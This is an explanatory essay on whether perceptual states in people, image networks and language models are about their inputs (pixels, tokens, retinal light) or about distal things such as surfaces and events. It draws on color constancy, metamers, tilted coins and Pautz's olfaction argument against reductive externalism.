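# Proximal and Distal Content in Models Trained on Pixels or Text

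## What is the difference between proximal and distal content?

An internal state of a perceiving system has proximal content if it is about the input that reaches the system, such as a pattern of light on the retina, and distal content if it is about the thing in the world behind that input, such as a cup on a table. Philosophers and psychologists drew the distinction for animals and people, but it also applies to artificial neural networks. A vision model takes in numbers that record pixels, and a language model takes in numbers that stand for pieces of text. Either model's internal states might be about those numbers or about the surfaces, objects and events behind them.

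### From a mug to a model

Picture a red mug on a desk, under a lamp, with a camera pointed at it. Light from the lamp strikes the glaze, which absorbs most of the short wavelengths and sends back a larger share of the long ones. Some of that light passes through the lens and lands on the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. The camera converts the charge in each cell into numbers and saves a picture, a grid of pixels with one number each for red, green and blue. An image network takes in this array and computes further numbers from it, layer by layer. The pattern of numbers inside the network while it processes an input is its activation. The whole chain runs:

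surface → reflected light → sensor → pixel values → activations

Now the mug falls off the desk and breaks, and a woman in the room sees it happen. She believes that the red mug broke, and she types "The red mug broke" in a message to a friend. Software cuts her sentence into tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of a word, and replaces every token with its number in a fixed list. A language model computes its activations from those numbers:

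event → perception → belief → sentence → tokens → activations

The text chain passes through a person's mind. The woman's belief is about the mug and could be wrong (perhaps a brown jug fell), whereas light bouncing off a glaze is not about anything and cannot be mistaken. She could also be lying or writing a short story, and the same tokens would reach the model. So a language model's states might be about tokens, broken crockery, or what people say and believe, and the last of these is not a candidate for the photograph. Light from the mug can reach the sensor without anyone believing anything about the mug, although people do influence the image chain by choosing what to photograph and often by labeling the training pictures after looking at them.

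### Representation, content and error

Machine-learning researchers use "representation" for almost any internal encoding of data that a model can operate on. Philosophers usually don't count a state as a representation just because it tracks some feature of the world, as Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. In the philosophers' stricter sense, a representation is an internal state that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. Its content is what it is about and how it represents that thing as being.

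The 2021 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses an example to distinguish a representation from its target and its content. Out of the corner of your eye, you glimpse some crumpled paper blowing down the street and see it as a cat. The representation is a state of your brain. Its target, the thing it is aimed at on this occasion, is the paper, and its content is *cat*. Misrepresentation is this kind of mismatch between target and content.

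Whether a state is inaccurate therefore depends on its content. Suppose a red bulb lights a white mug, and the camera records the same pixel values that the red mug gave under the ordinary lamp. The network's activations will then be the same for both mugs. They are accurate both times if they are about the pixel values, but wrong about the white mug if they are about the color of the glaze. The same is true of states about the woman's message. If she honestly mistook a jug for the mug, a state about the event is inaccurate, while a state about her belief is accurate. If she lied, both are inaccurate, and only a state about what she wrote is accurate.

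The proximal stimulus is the input at the system's boundary: light on the retina for a person, an array of pixel values for an image network, or a sequence of tokens for a language model. A distal property is a property of the thing that causes the input, such as the color of a mug. The content of ordinary vision seems entirely distal. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a chair across the room. You see it as a solid object some distance away, and if you saw it as a stream of light or a pattern of firing in your retinas, you would not try to walk over and sit on it.

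### Why every link is a candidate

It is hard to say why you represent the chair and not the light. The simplest proposal, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, is that a state means whatever reliably causes it. Cows reliably cause a certain state in your brain, so that state means that there is a cow. But as Garson points out in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, a cow-shaped pattern on your retina also reliably causes that state, so the theory gives no reason to prefer the cow. Nobody holds the crude theory, but Garson argues that the same problem arises for theories people do hold.

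In the mug example, red glaze under an ordinary lamp reliably causes a certain activation in the network. So do long-wavelength light at the lens, the charge in the sensor's cells, and high numbers in the red channel, so they all pass the theory's test. The causal chain also extends back beyond the mug. The factory that dipped the mug in red glaze is among the causes of the activation, but no one thinks the activation is about the factory. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober draw a causal chain with a more distant cause on one side of the right answer and a nearer cause on the other, so a theory can err by choosing a cause that is too distant or too near.

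Bare statistics, if anything, pull toward the near end of the chain. Roche and Sober work with cases in which each cause "screens off" the causes before it. Write B for a belief that there is a dog, X for the presence of the dog and C for the state of the retina. Then

Pr(B | C and X) = Pr(B | C)

so that, once you know the state of the retina, learning whether a dog was really there does not change the probability of the belief. In an ordinary image network, screening off is exact, because the activations are a mathematical function of the pixel values and nothing else. It is tempting to conclude that the activations must be about pixels. That proves far too much. The same reasoning would make every human perception a perception of the retina, or of whichever nerve fired last.

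The crude theory also makes mistaken beliefs impossible. If distant foxes sometimes cause the dog belief, its content becomes *dog or distant fox*, and the belief is true whichever animal causes it. Philosophers distinguish this failure from choosing the wrong link in the causal chain, because the dog and the fox are alternative causes at the same point in the chain, while the dog and the retinal pattern are at different points. The distality problem is to explain why a state represents the distal thing rather than a nearer link. Proposed solutions draw on a system's evolution or training, what it can learn, and the variety of inputs that lead to the same state.

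### What the toad sees

Toads hunt worms, and a group of cells in the toad's midbrain, called T5(2), becomes active when a worm crawls past. The cells respond to shape and motion. In laboratory experiments, a toad will hunt a strip of cardboard that moves lengthwise, but almost never one that stands upright and moves sideways.

Garson lists three things that philosophers have said the cells represent: a worm, an edible snack, or a small elongated object moving parallel to its longest axis. A toad that snaps at the cardboard has made a mistake if the content is *worm* or *snack*, but not if it is *small elongated object*. These philosophers agree that the state is about the object in front of the toad, but disagree about which of the object's properties the toad represents. Philosophers call this the "vertical" problem.

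The distality problem, also called the "horizontal" problem, is whether the state is about that object or about a worm-shaped pattern on the retina. The two problems are easy to confuse because the answers can agree about a given case. A state about a small elongated object and a state about a worm-shaped retinal pattern are both accurate when the cardboard goes by. The answers differ when an experimenter projects the pattern directly onto the retina with no moving object present, because then only the state about the retinal pattern is accurate.

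If a network can tell mugs from bowls, we learn something about how finely it sorts its inputs, but not whether its states are about mugs or about the pixel patterns that pictures of mugs tend to contain.

### Two sheets of paper

Color is a good place to study the distality problem, because the physics of light lets the proximal stimulus and the distal property come apart by measurable amounts. Surface reflectance is the share of the incoming light that a surface sends back, whatever light falls on it. Illumination, as Todd (2024) defines it in *A tutorial on the physics of light and image shading*, is the amount of light energy that shines on a unit area of a surface. For a matte surface, to a first approximation:

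light reaching the sensor = reflectance × illumination

A sheet of white paper with a reflectance of 0.9 is in a room where the illumination is 10 units, and a sheet of black paper with a reflectance of 0.05 is in sunlight, where the illumination is 1,000 units.

| Sheet | Reflectance | Illumination | Light reaching the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper indoors | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| Black paper in sunlight | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 |

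The black paper in sunlight reflects more than five times as much light as the white paper indoors, so a light meter would give a higher reading for the black paper. The units are arbitrary, but the hundredfold gap between room and sun is realistic, since office lighting is a few hundred lux (the standard unit of illumination) and direct sunlight is tens of thousands. Heeger describes the same case in *Perception 30 Lecture Notes* and calls it surprising that the papers still look white and black.

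*Is artists' perception more veridical?* counts illumination as distal along with reflectance, since the lamp and the sun are also out in the world. Only the product of the two reaches the eye or the sensor, so a single measurement cannot recover the reflectance. A reading of 50 could come from black paper in the sun (0.05 × 1,000) or from mid-gray paper in a light a tenth as strong (0.5 × 100). Comparing two surfaces under the same light helps, because the illumination cancels out of the ratio. White paper sends 18 times as much light as black paper, however strong the light is. *The Concept of Symmetry and the Theory of Perception* describes this comparison as the oldest model of how people judge lightness, and adds that it fails in natural three-dimensional scenes. For instance, the ratio misleads if one sheet lies in shadow.

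For color, the same multiplication applies at each wavelength. *Spectral Sharpening of Color Sensors* writes it as C(λ) = R(λ)E(λ), where λ is the wavelength, R the reflectance, E the light falling on the surface (the illuminant) and C the light that comes back. The eye reduces C to three numbers, one for each type of cone cell, and a camera does something similar with its three color channels. The numbers for white paper therefore shift toward red at sunset and toward blue under cloud. A high value in the red channel may be due to the glaze on the mug or to the time of day.

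### How the models get their states

An image network begins with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how each layer's activations depend on the layer before. A training program feeds it a picture, compares the output with a target, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats this with many pictures. The input is always pixels, but the target may be a label such as "mug" or the pixel values of a patch that the program has blanked out of the picture. Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, trained a network whose targets were distal quantities. They used virtual scenes because the software that draws each scene can also output the reflectance at every pixel. Their test pictures measured 256 by 256 pixels with three color channels,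 or 196,608 numbers per picture.

Language models are usually trained to predict the next token. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the text reads "The mug fell and broke", and the model gave "broke" a probability of 0.25 after the first four words, the error is about 1.39. With a probability of 0.5, the error would be about 0.69. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this error over an enormous body of text, and no step of the calculation compares the output with a mug. Developers usually add preference training, which adjusts the weights further using human or automated judgments of the model's answers, but for a text-only model those judgments are also about text.

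To find out what information a trained network's activations contain, researchers often use a probe, a simple model trained to estimate some quantity from the activations. An experimenter might photograph several hundred sheets of paper of known reflectance in various lights, run the photographs through a network, fit a weighted sum of one layer's activations to estimate reflectance, and test it on new photographs. These could include white paper indoors and black paper in the sun, because a probe that tracked only the amount of light would rank them backwards. Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and the network may not use it. The same layer may also support accurate probes for both reflectance and raw pixel brightness. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations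 and any given property grows with model size.

An intervention tests whether the network uses what a probe has found. The experimenter keeps the photograph the same, changes the activation, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose the probe has found a direction in the activations that goes with higher reflectance. If the network relies on that direction, pushing the activation for the black sheet along it should shift the output from "black" toward "white". This is stronger evidence than a probe alone can give, but it doesn't establish which link in the chain the state is about. The network could use a state to name the colors of papers even if that state is about some complicated pattern of pixels. Deciding between these possibilities requires a theory of content as well as an experiment.

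### What hangs on it for experience

Phenomenal character is what it is like to have an experience, such as how the mug's red looks to someone. Representationalism is the view that an experience's phenomenal character consists in its representing certain properties in the right way, and its defenders usually have in mind distal properties such as surface color. If they are right, an image network whose states were only about pixel values would lack something that color experience requires, even if it reliably named the colors of mugs. A network whose states were about surface color would meet that requirement but might still not have experiences, because it might not represent color in the right way. For a text-only model, there is a prior question of whether its states are about color at all. It was trained on a vast number of sentences about red things, and its states could be about the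 color, the word "red", or what the people who wrote those sentences believed.

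## Why do representationalist theories of experience need distal properties?

In its most basic form, representationalism does not limit which properties an experience can represent. It allows the claim that the look of a red mug consists in representing a pattern of light on the retina. Hardly any representationalists make this claim, partly because of what experience is like and partly because many of them want to explain representation in physical terms.

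### One relation with three features

In *Representationalism About Consciousness*, Pautz (2020) begins by comparing experience with belief. If you believe that the ball in the next room is blue, you attribute blueness to something, even if the ball is green or no longer there. Representationalists think that experience works similarly. Someone who hallucinates a blue ball is in a state that attributes blueness, roundness and a position to something in front of them, although nothing there has those properties. On this view, they are not looking at a blue, round picture inside their head. Such a picture is especially hard to believe in when the hallucination is of a hazy tiger, because the picture would need a definite number of stripes.

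But you can also believe, with your eyes shut, that a blue ball is in front of you, and then nothing looks blue. Representationalists reply that experience represents properties in a special way. Pautz complains that they have never adequately explained what that way is, and proposes to define it by what it does. In his final formulation, representationalism is the claim that there is a unique relation R between people and properties such that:

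1. having an experience with a certain character consists in standing in R to a certain array of perceptible properties;
2. anyone who stands in R to a property can thereby have beliefs that attribute it to things, and can know what the property is like;
3. a person can stand in R to a property even when nothing around them has it.

We can call this relation conscious representation. By the first condition, seeing a blue ball consists entirely in standing in R to being blue, being round and being in front of you. If two experiences differ in character, they must differ in the properties they represent. Two people looking at different but identical-looking balls can have the same experience, because the experience doesn't depend on which ball is there.

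None of the three conditions refers to surfaces or retinas, so they leave open which properties an experience represents. Pautz uses this freedom to answer objections. Whenever an opponent finds a difference between two experiences, a representationalist can say that the experiences represent different properties.

### Colors as ways of reflecting light

Many representationalists want to explain experience, not just describe its structure. According to Papineau in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, they plan to explain sensory consciousness in terms of representation and then reduce representation to correlations between internal states and conditions in the environment. Pautz calls this view reductive-externalist representationalism and lists David Armstrong, Fred Dretske, Michael Tye, Alex Byrne, and David Hilbert among its defenders.

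The view identifies a color with a type of reflectance, a way of reflecting light that things had before there were any eyes. It also identifies consciously representing a color with being in an internal state that has the biological function of indicating that color and is poised to guide thought and action.

A state indicates a property, roughly in Dretske's sense (*Naturalizing the Mind*, 1995), if it normally occurs only when the property is present. Thermometers have states whose function is to indicate temperatures. A state with such a function can be in error, because it can occur without the property it is supposed to indicate. When a white mug under a red bulb looks red to you, you are in a state whose function is to indicate red glaze, though the mug has none. The requirement that the state be poised excludes simpler cases. A single-celled organism may have states that indicate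 light and dark, but few people think it has experiences.

Tye explains what "poised" means in *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995), in an extract that Frankish (2005) reprints in *Consciousness*. The outputs of the visual system are poised in that they stand ready to produce beliefs and desires directly, provided the person is paying attention and has the right concepts. They need not produce any. The earlier stages of visual processing supply information for these outputs but have no sensory character of their own. Tye can therefore allow that some early stage of vision represents the pattern on the retina. Only the content of the output matters to sensory character, and for perception he takes that content to consist of the features of the environment that our sensory states track in optimal conditions. Byrne and Hilbert (2003) similarly point out in *Color realism and color science*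 that if an early stage of vision represents edges, blobs and bars, it doesn't follow that the person's experience does.

These philosophers agree on less than their shared label suggests. Byrne and Hilbert argue that colors are types of reflectance, but they find none of the naturalistic theories of representation convincing, so the claim about biological functions isn't theirs. Tye defended both claims again in *Consciousness, Color, and Content* (2000), but he no longer thinks consciousness reduces to anything physical. He still holds that what an experience represents fixes its specific character, according to Closer To Truth's *Tye’s Irreducible Consciousness*.

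If the reductive externalists are right, any two creatures have the same color experience if their internal states indicate the same reflectance and are poised in the same way to influence belief and action, however their brains process the signal. Pautz thinks that neuroscience refutes this view. But even someone who accepts the view should ask why the represented property has to belong to a distal object, such as a mug. The pattern of light on the retina is also a physical property, and brain states correlate with it more closely than with the mug's reflectance.

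### Looking for the retina

In 1990 the philosopher Gilbert Harman invited his readers to look at a tree and try to turn their attention to features of the experience itself. He predicted that they would find only features of the tree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) recounts. Philosophers call this the argument from transparency, because we seem to see straight through the experience to the thing. Applied to the mug on the desk, it runs:

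1. Someone who attends to what it is like to see the mug finds a redness that seems to belong to the mug, and nothing that seems to belong to an eye.
2. The properties that make up the character of the experience are the ones that attention finds.
3. So those properties at least seem to belong to things out in space, and not to the retina.

The conclusion is about how things seem because experience may not reveal what a property is. Water doesn't look like H2O, and Byrne and Hilbert do not claim that red looks to anyone like a type of reflectance. A defender of proximal content could similarly say that redness is really a pattern of light on the retina, which we mistake for a feature of mugs. That would make every ordinary color experience an illusion, since the redness appears to be on the mug and the pattern is inside the eye. Universal illusion is a coherent position, and Byrne and Hilbert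 quote several color scientists who think that no physical object is colored. But a proximal theory would have to accept it just to keep the content of experience on the retina.

As the encyclopedia points out, Harman's exercise makes it very plausible that experience represents external objects and their apparent properties, which is not very controversial. Some representationalists also want to use transparency to show that nothing else contributes to the character of experience. For that, they must add that any further contribution would be open to introspection, and that we never find one when we introspect. Ned Block says he does find such features, which he calls mental paint. If he is right, representing distal properties might still be necessary for color experience, but it would not account for all of its character.

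### Carrying the paper outdoors

Byrne and Hilbert rely more on color constancy, the tendency of a surface to go on looking the same color when the light on it changes. Tomatoes don't seem to change color when someone carries them from a sunny garden into a kitchen with an incandescent lamp. Their argument is roughly this:

1. It is the surfaces of objects that look colored, and our perceptions of color are often accurate.
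2. The apparent color of a surface stays approximately the same when the light changes.
3. So color must be a property that a surface keeps through changes in the light.
4. It must also be a property that the visual system could plausibly recover from the responses of three types of cone.
5. Surface reflectance meets both requirements, and the light coming off the surface fails the first.

The two sheets of paper show that a proximal reading makes false predictions. If how light or dark a sheet looks consists in representing the amount of light that it sends to the eye, the black sheet in the sun should look much lighter than the white sheet indoors. Carrying the white sheet outdoors should also change how it looks more than swapping it for the black sheet under the same illumination would. The move raises the light it sends from 9 units to 900, a factor of 100, while the swap changes the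 light by a factor of only 18. But we know from reading outdoors that taking a white page into the sun changes how the paper looks less than replacing it with black paper would.

A more elaborate proximal reading avoids this result. The ratio between the light from white paper and the light from black paper beside it stays the same when the papers are moved outdoors, and that ratio is also present on the retina. If the experience represents ratios in the retinal image, the papers should keep looking white and black. Constancy rules out the idea that we see amounts of light at points on the retina, but a theory of content still has to address other patterns in the input.

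The approximation in premise 2 is sometimes rough. A color constancy index is 0 when a person's answers follow the light reaching the eye and 1 when they follow surface reflectance. The *Table of Color Constancy Indices and Experimental Methods* lists scores from 0.66 to 0.86 for several experiments in which people judged whether two patches were the same paper under different lights. Delahunt and Brainard obtained 0.23 in one experiment, where they asked people to match colors without specifying that they should match the paper. Their lights and display also differed, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. But a person can correctly judge that two patches are the same paper even when they look rather different, so the high scores may partly measure that judgment rather than how the patches look.

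Constancy also leaves open what the stable property is. Chirimuuta, in *Reflectance Realism and Colour Constancy*, questions whether color science supports Hilbert's step from constancy to reflectance. Keith Allen, quoted in Mizrahi (2022), also starts from constancy and concludes that colors are independent properties of things in our environment, but he does not identify them with reflectances. Allen and the reflectance theorists both accept premise 3, and that premise is enough to make color distal.

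### What seeing lets people think about

Pautz's second condition, cognitive access, supplies another argument. He directs it against the theory that experiences are simply patterns of neural activity, but it bears on retinal patterns too:

1. Seeing round balls and red mugs enables people to think about roundness and redness and to attribute them to things.
2. An experience gives this ability directly only for the properties that it consciously represents.
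3. So the experience consciously represents properties of the kind that people attribute to balls and mugs.

The best evidence comes from hallucination. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome can see vivid, detailed things that aren't there. Pautz imagines one of them hallucinating an intricate shape that she could never have thought up unaided. During the hallucination, she can wonder whether anything really has that shape. Nothing in the room or in her brain has it, yet the experience lets her think about it.

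If vision represented retinal patterns, it should make people good at thinking about their retinas, but it doesn't. Anatomists had to discover the retinal image, and most people learn of it from a diagram. The argument is weaker for shape, because a patch on the retina also has an outline, and a mind acquainted only with such patches might form some concept of a circle. But that mind would find it harder to form the concept of a solid ball three feet away, which is what people come to think about when they look at one.

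Pautz does not think this argument supports externalism. He holds that a brain alone in empty space could have an experience as of a round, blue ball, and could think about roundness because of that experience, without ever having been in contact with a ball. If so, the properties in the experience are distal in kind, but a causal link to distal things does not explain why they are there. Reductive externalists reject the example because nothing gave the brain's states the function of indicating anything.

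### The tilted coin

So far the input has changed while the appearance has stayed roughly the same, but sometimes the appearance changes too. If you tilt a round coin 60 degrees away from you, the outline it projects toward your eye is half as high as it is wide (the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5). The coin still looks round, but many people say that in another way it looks elliptical, and its image on the retina is an ellipse.

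Philosophers have argued for centuries about how we see a tilted coin. Jorge Morales, Axel Bax and Chaz Firestone tested this in nine experiments, which Nautilus describes in *This Vision Experiment Resolved a Centuries-Old Philosophical Debate*. They showed people two coins at a time and asked them to pick out the genuine ellipse as fast as they could. People took longer when the other coin was a circle tilted so that its outline was elliptical. The experimenters concluded that we see objects as having both an objective shape and a perspectival one. In their abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints in *‘Philosophy experiment’ tests our ability to see the world as it is*, they start from the principle that people perceive the distal environment and not the stimulation it causes, then ask whether the ellipse really disappears from perception.

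Slower searching does not settle how the coin looks, because the perspectival shape could affect where people direct their attention without the two coins looking alike, as Henke and Weksler propose in *(Un)conscious Perspectival Shape and Attention Guidance in Visual Search*. Burge and Burge (2022) object to the central claim that perception represents perspectival shapes in addition to the distal shapes of objects. In reply, *Perspectival shapes are viewpoint-dependent relational properties* (2022) defends the view in its title, on which the ellipse would be a property the coin has in relation to a viewpoint.

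Representationalists usually take that position too. They allow that the coin does look elliptical in a way, and they add the ellipse to the content of the experience. Harman had already included features of the tree "from here". Representationalists must also account for Christopher Peacocke's well-known example, in which two trees look equally tall but the nearer one takes up more of your visual field. If both are 10 meters high and stand 50 and 100 meters away, the nearer one spans about 11 degrees and the farther about 6. Tye replies that the experience represents these visual angles as well as the heights. Susanna Schellenberg makes a similar proposal about properties that objects have in relation to the viewer's situation. Byrne adds much less, only that the experience represents one tree as farther away.

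Strictly speaking, visual angles and perspectival ellipses don't let proximal content back in. A coin projects an ellipse toward a given spot in the room whether or not an eye is there. As with the toad's worm, projecting the ellipse straight onto the retina would separate the two contents, because a state about a coin's outline would then be wrong, while a state about the retinal image would be right.

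But this answer loses the support that constancy gave to distal content. Constancy favored surface color over retinal light because the surface stays the same while the light varies. The elliptical outline that the coin has from the viewer's position changes whenever the coin turns, as the retinal image does, so constancy gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The case for attributing the ellipse to the coin has to rest on transparency, on the fact that the coin itself looks elliptical. A reductive externalist also has to show that some state of the visual system has the function of indicating this outline, and that this state is poised to guide thought. Byrne's reply about the trees avoids that burden because distance is an ordinary distal property.

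### The half-shaded wall

Color has its own version of the coin. A white wall stands half in sunlight and half in the shadow of a bookcase. It looks white all over, and nobody would think of repainting the shaded half, but the halves plainly don't look the same. If color experience represented reflectance and nothing else, they would have to. Compare a second wall, evenly lit, with one half painted dark gray:

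| Part of wall | Reflectance | Illumination | Light reaching the eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, in the light | 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| White, in shadow | 0.9 | 20 | 18 |
| Dark gray, in the light | 0.18 | 100 | 18 |

Representationalists can say that the experience represents both the reflectance of each region and the illumination on it. The lit and shaded halves of the white wall are then represented as having the same reflectance but different illumination, which fits the fact that they look alike in one way and different in another. This content is distal because shadows, like paint, are out in the room.

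A content consisting only of the amount of light at each point does worse, because it would be the same for the shaded white paint and the gray paint. Both send 18 units of light to the eye, yet people in an ordinary room can usually tell a shadow from a coat of paint. They rely on clues such as the soft edge of the shadow and the bookcase that casts it. Those clues are also in the retinal image, so a sufficiently complicated pattern of input could again account for the difference. The wall example rules out only a color experience whose sole contents are reflectances.

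Representationalists sometimes blame the viewing conditions instead of adding a property. A chip that looks orange on a dark background looks brown on a light one, although its reflectance hasn't changed. Byrne and Hilbert reply that needing a lighter surround to see brown doesn't make brown a relation to the surround. The visual system probably uses light from the whole scene to recover reflectance, so a chip seen in isolation may often look the wrong color.

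Blur is harder for representationalists to explain. When you take off your glasses, the retinal image changes and so does the character of your experience, but the ball in front of you doesn't seem to have changed. Tye argues that the blurred experience represents less about where the edges are, while Keith Allen thinks it represents too many edges. Pautz suggests that, if both accounts fail, a representationalist could posit a special property of being blurred, which the experience represents but nothing has. He is right that the bare theory can always make some such move, though he admits that it isn't always plausible. Positing a property that nothing has looks hopeless for the reductive version, because a state can't acquire the function of indicating a property by occurring in the presence of things that have it if nothing ever does.

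### Different surfaces, same look

Reflectance theorists face another difficulty, even with plain, matte surfaces in good light. Two surfaces with quite different reflectances can match exactly in color under a given light, because the eye gets all its color information from just three types of cone. Such pairs are called metamers.

A toy example shows how it happens. Divide the visible spectrum into four bands, from short wavelengths to long, and imagine an eye with three types of cone, each of which adds up the light in two neighboring bands. Surface A reflects half the light in every band. Surface B reflects 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.3 of it. Under an even light of 10 units per band, every cone responds to both surfaces with 10, and the surfaces look the same. If the light in the fourth band doubles, they stop matching:

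| Surface and light | Short cone (bands 1 and 2) | Middle cone (bands 2 and 3) | Long cone (bands 3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, even light | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B, even light | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A, extra light in band 4 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| B, extra light in band 4 | 10 | 10 | 13 |

Real spectra have far more than four bands and real cones overlap more, so surfaces can match in many more ways. Byrne and Hilbert show four reflectance curves of very different shapes that all match for a standard observer under one standard light. They think metamers are probably uncommon among natural objects, but modern dyes, paints and screens produce many near matches.

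Surfaces A and B look the same shade of gray, and there is no reason to identify that shade with A's reflectance rather than B's. Byrne and Hilbert conclude that every shade is a type, a set of reflectances that look alike to us. A surface has this shade of gray if its reflectance is A's, or B's, or any of the indefinitely many others in the set, so philosophers call the property disjunctive. Byrne and Hilbert point out that they needed types anyway, since two purple things seldom have the same reflectance.

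Byrne and Hilbert admit that these sets wouldn't interest a physicist who didn't care about human perceivers, but they deny that this makes colors subjective. Whether a ruby's reflectance belongs to the set is a fact about the ruby, and it would have been a fact even if humans had never evolved. This is a good answer, but it doesn't settle which surfaces belong together. Surfaces A and B match under one light and differ under another, and Byrne and Hilbert define a determinate shade by what normal observers can tell apart in normal circumstances, so the sets depend on which lights count as normal. They acknowledge that specifying the right observers and conditions is a real difficulty for a rival theory that colors are dispositions to cause experiences, and it seems to be a difficulty for their theory too.

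A red stoplight and a red tomato can look the same color, but the stoplight's color has little to do with the light it reflects. Byrne and Hilbert therefore replace reflectance with a broader property, productance, which also counts the light that a surface emits or transmits. At a given wavelength, productance is all the light that leaves the surface divided by the light that falls on it. A lamp that reflects a fifth of the light at some wavelength and emits 50 units of its own has a productance of 0.7 when 100 units fall on it (20 reflected plus 50 emitted, divided by 100). For an ordinary matte surface, productance is the same as reflectance.

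Gray paper sends different light to the eye in every different illumination, so a proximal content for gray would be an endless list of inputs. Reflectance theorists are in a poor position to object to this, because their own disjunctive account makes gray an endless list of reflectances. In the even light of the toy example, the proximal description is the simpler one, because the three cones respond to both surfaces with 10, 10 and 10, although the surfaces reflect different shares of the light in all four bands.

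## Could sensory character depend on something other than distal content?

Smell gives reductive externalists more trouble than color does. Similar molecules often smell different, which is hard to explain if the character of a smell consists in what our states have the function of indicating, since the obvious candidates are types of molecule. *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do* (Dikeçligil and Gottfried, 2023) reports that molecules from five different structural classes all smell of musk, while their mirror images do not. It also describes a 2017 contest in which 22 teams tried to predict smells from chemical features. They predicted intensity and pleasantness well, but their predictions for 19 descriptive words had correlations of only 0.21 for individuals and 0.41 for the population.

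Better predictions of how molecules smell would not by themselves be enough to defend externalism. How something smells depends on the molecule, the nose and the brain, so a good enough program could learn which molecules people call musky even if musks have nothing in common except their effect on us.

### Citrus or mint

Pautz builds an argument on three molecules. Citral and R-limonene both smell of citrus, and R-carvone smells of mint. But R-limonene is closer in structure to R-carvone than to citral. Citral is an open chain of carbon atoms, while the other two share a ring. R-carvone has one oxygen atom where R-limonene has two hydrogens. Pautz says that the brain's responses group the molecules by smell rather than by structure. He cites a 2009 experiment in which Howard and colleagues used fMRI, which measures blood flow as a sign of neural activity, to compare the patterns that different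 odorants produce.

The evidence is a little more limited than Pautz's example suggests. He adapts his drawing of the three molecules from an article by Margot, while the experiment, as Dikeçligil and Gottfried describe it, used four easily distinguishable odorants. In the posterior piriform cortex, a region that processes smell, odorants from the same category (minty, for instance) produced more similar patterns than odorants from different categories (minty and woody). Four odorants give only six pairs to compare, so Pautz's phrase "perfect agreement" is too strong, though he cites other studies that support the same conclusion.

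He then imagines that humans had evolved differently, so that R-limonene produced a pattern close to the one for R-carvone. With invented numbers for the responses of three groups of cells, the two cases look like this:

| Odorant | Actual brain | Imagined brain |
|---|---|---|
| Citral | 9, 7, 1 | 9, 7, 1 |
| R-limonene | 8, 8, 1 | 2, 2, 8 |
| R-carvone | 1, 2, 9 | 1, 2, 9 |

If we add up the differences group by group, R-limonene is 2 units from citral and 21 from R-carvone in the actual brain. In the imagined brain it is 19 from citral and 2 from R-carvone. Pautz stipulates that the new pattern has the same function as the old one, just as words in different languages can stand for the same thing. His argument then runs:

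1. In both cases, your state has the function of indicating R-limonene and is poised to guide thought and action.
2. If reductive externalism is true, R-limonene therefore smells the same to you in both cases.
3. But the similarity of smells follows the similarity of brain patterns, so in the imagined case R-limonene smells minty.
4. It actually smells of citrus, so reductive externalism is false.

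Philosophers have often attacked externalism with intuitions about brains in vats, or about people who see red where others see green. Pautz (2014), in *Ignoring the real problems for phenomenal externalism*, thinks that these intuitions are too controversial to refute it and that the real trouble comes from psychophysics and neuroscience. Pain intensity, in one of his examples, rises in step with firing rates in the brain but is only loosely related to the extent of the injury. Pautz (2024), in *Perception and illusion*, describes a case from speech in which an experimenter gradually lengthens the delay before a speaker's vocal cords start to vibrate, and at a certain point listeners abruptly switch from hearing "da" to hearing "ta".

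### What externalists can reply

Step 3 goes beyond the data. The experiments compared different odorants in brains like ours, and Pautz applies the result to one odorant in two differently evolved brains. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but an externalist can accept every fMRI result and still reject it. They can say that in the imagined case R-limonene smells just as it does now, and you merely classify it with the mints. This reply has a serious drawback, because it implies that you would be wrong all your life about which of your own smell experiences resemble each other.

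A better reply is that Pautz has picked the wrong distal property. Dikeçligil and Gottfried suggest that the olfactory system may group odors by what their sources mean for the animal, and that molecules seem to predict smells only because similar sources give off similar molecules. Smells might then represent distal properties like *from citrus fruit* or *from a minty plant*, which could match how people sort smells far better than molecular structure does. In the imagined case, a brain that has always treated R-limonene as minty may have a state with a different function, even if Pautz stipulates otherwise. That depends on whether a state's function comes from what triggers it or from how the rest of the animal uses it, which theorists of biological function disagree about.

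Externalists can also ask which neural pattern matters. Gottfried, Winston and Dolan (2006), in *Dissociable Codes of Odor Quality and Odorant Structure in Human Piriform Cortex*, gave people pairs of sniffs. The two odorants in a pair could share a quality (lemon-like or vegetable-like) or a chemical group (alcohol or aldehyde). A region that codes for quality should respond less when the quality repeats, whatever the chemistry. The posterior piriform cortex behaved this way, but the anterior part responded to the chemistry and not the quality. Some neural patterns therefore match the molecules and others match the smells, so the claim that character follows the brain is true only of the right part of the brain. An internalist has to explain what makes it the right part.

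Learning experiments give Pautz only limited support, because externalists can explain them too. In one, people could not tell two mirror-image molecules apart by smell until experimenters paired one molecule with mild shocks to the foot. The piriform patterns for the two molecules also became more distinct. An internalist will say that the smell changed with the brain, but an externalist can say that the people had started to detect a difference between the molecules that was already there.

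Other defenders hold that smells are objective properties that depend on molecular types but are not identical to them. Pautz finds this view coherent but very odd, because it would require an endless list of irregular connections, one for every smell. *In Defense of the Armchair* defends naïve realism, on which perceiving something is a direct relation to it. It argues that naïve realists already regard colors and other sensible qualities as irreducible features of external objects, so the findings are consistent with their view. Even Hilbert and Klein, who defend the reductive theory against Pautz in *No problem*, say that belief in the theory is not their reason for defending it, though they find external content plausible.

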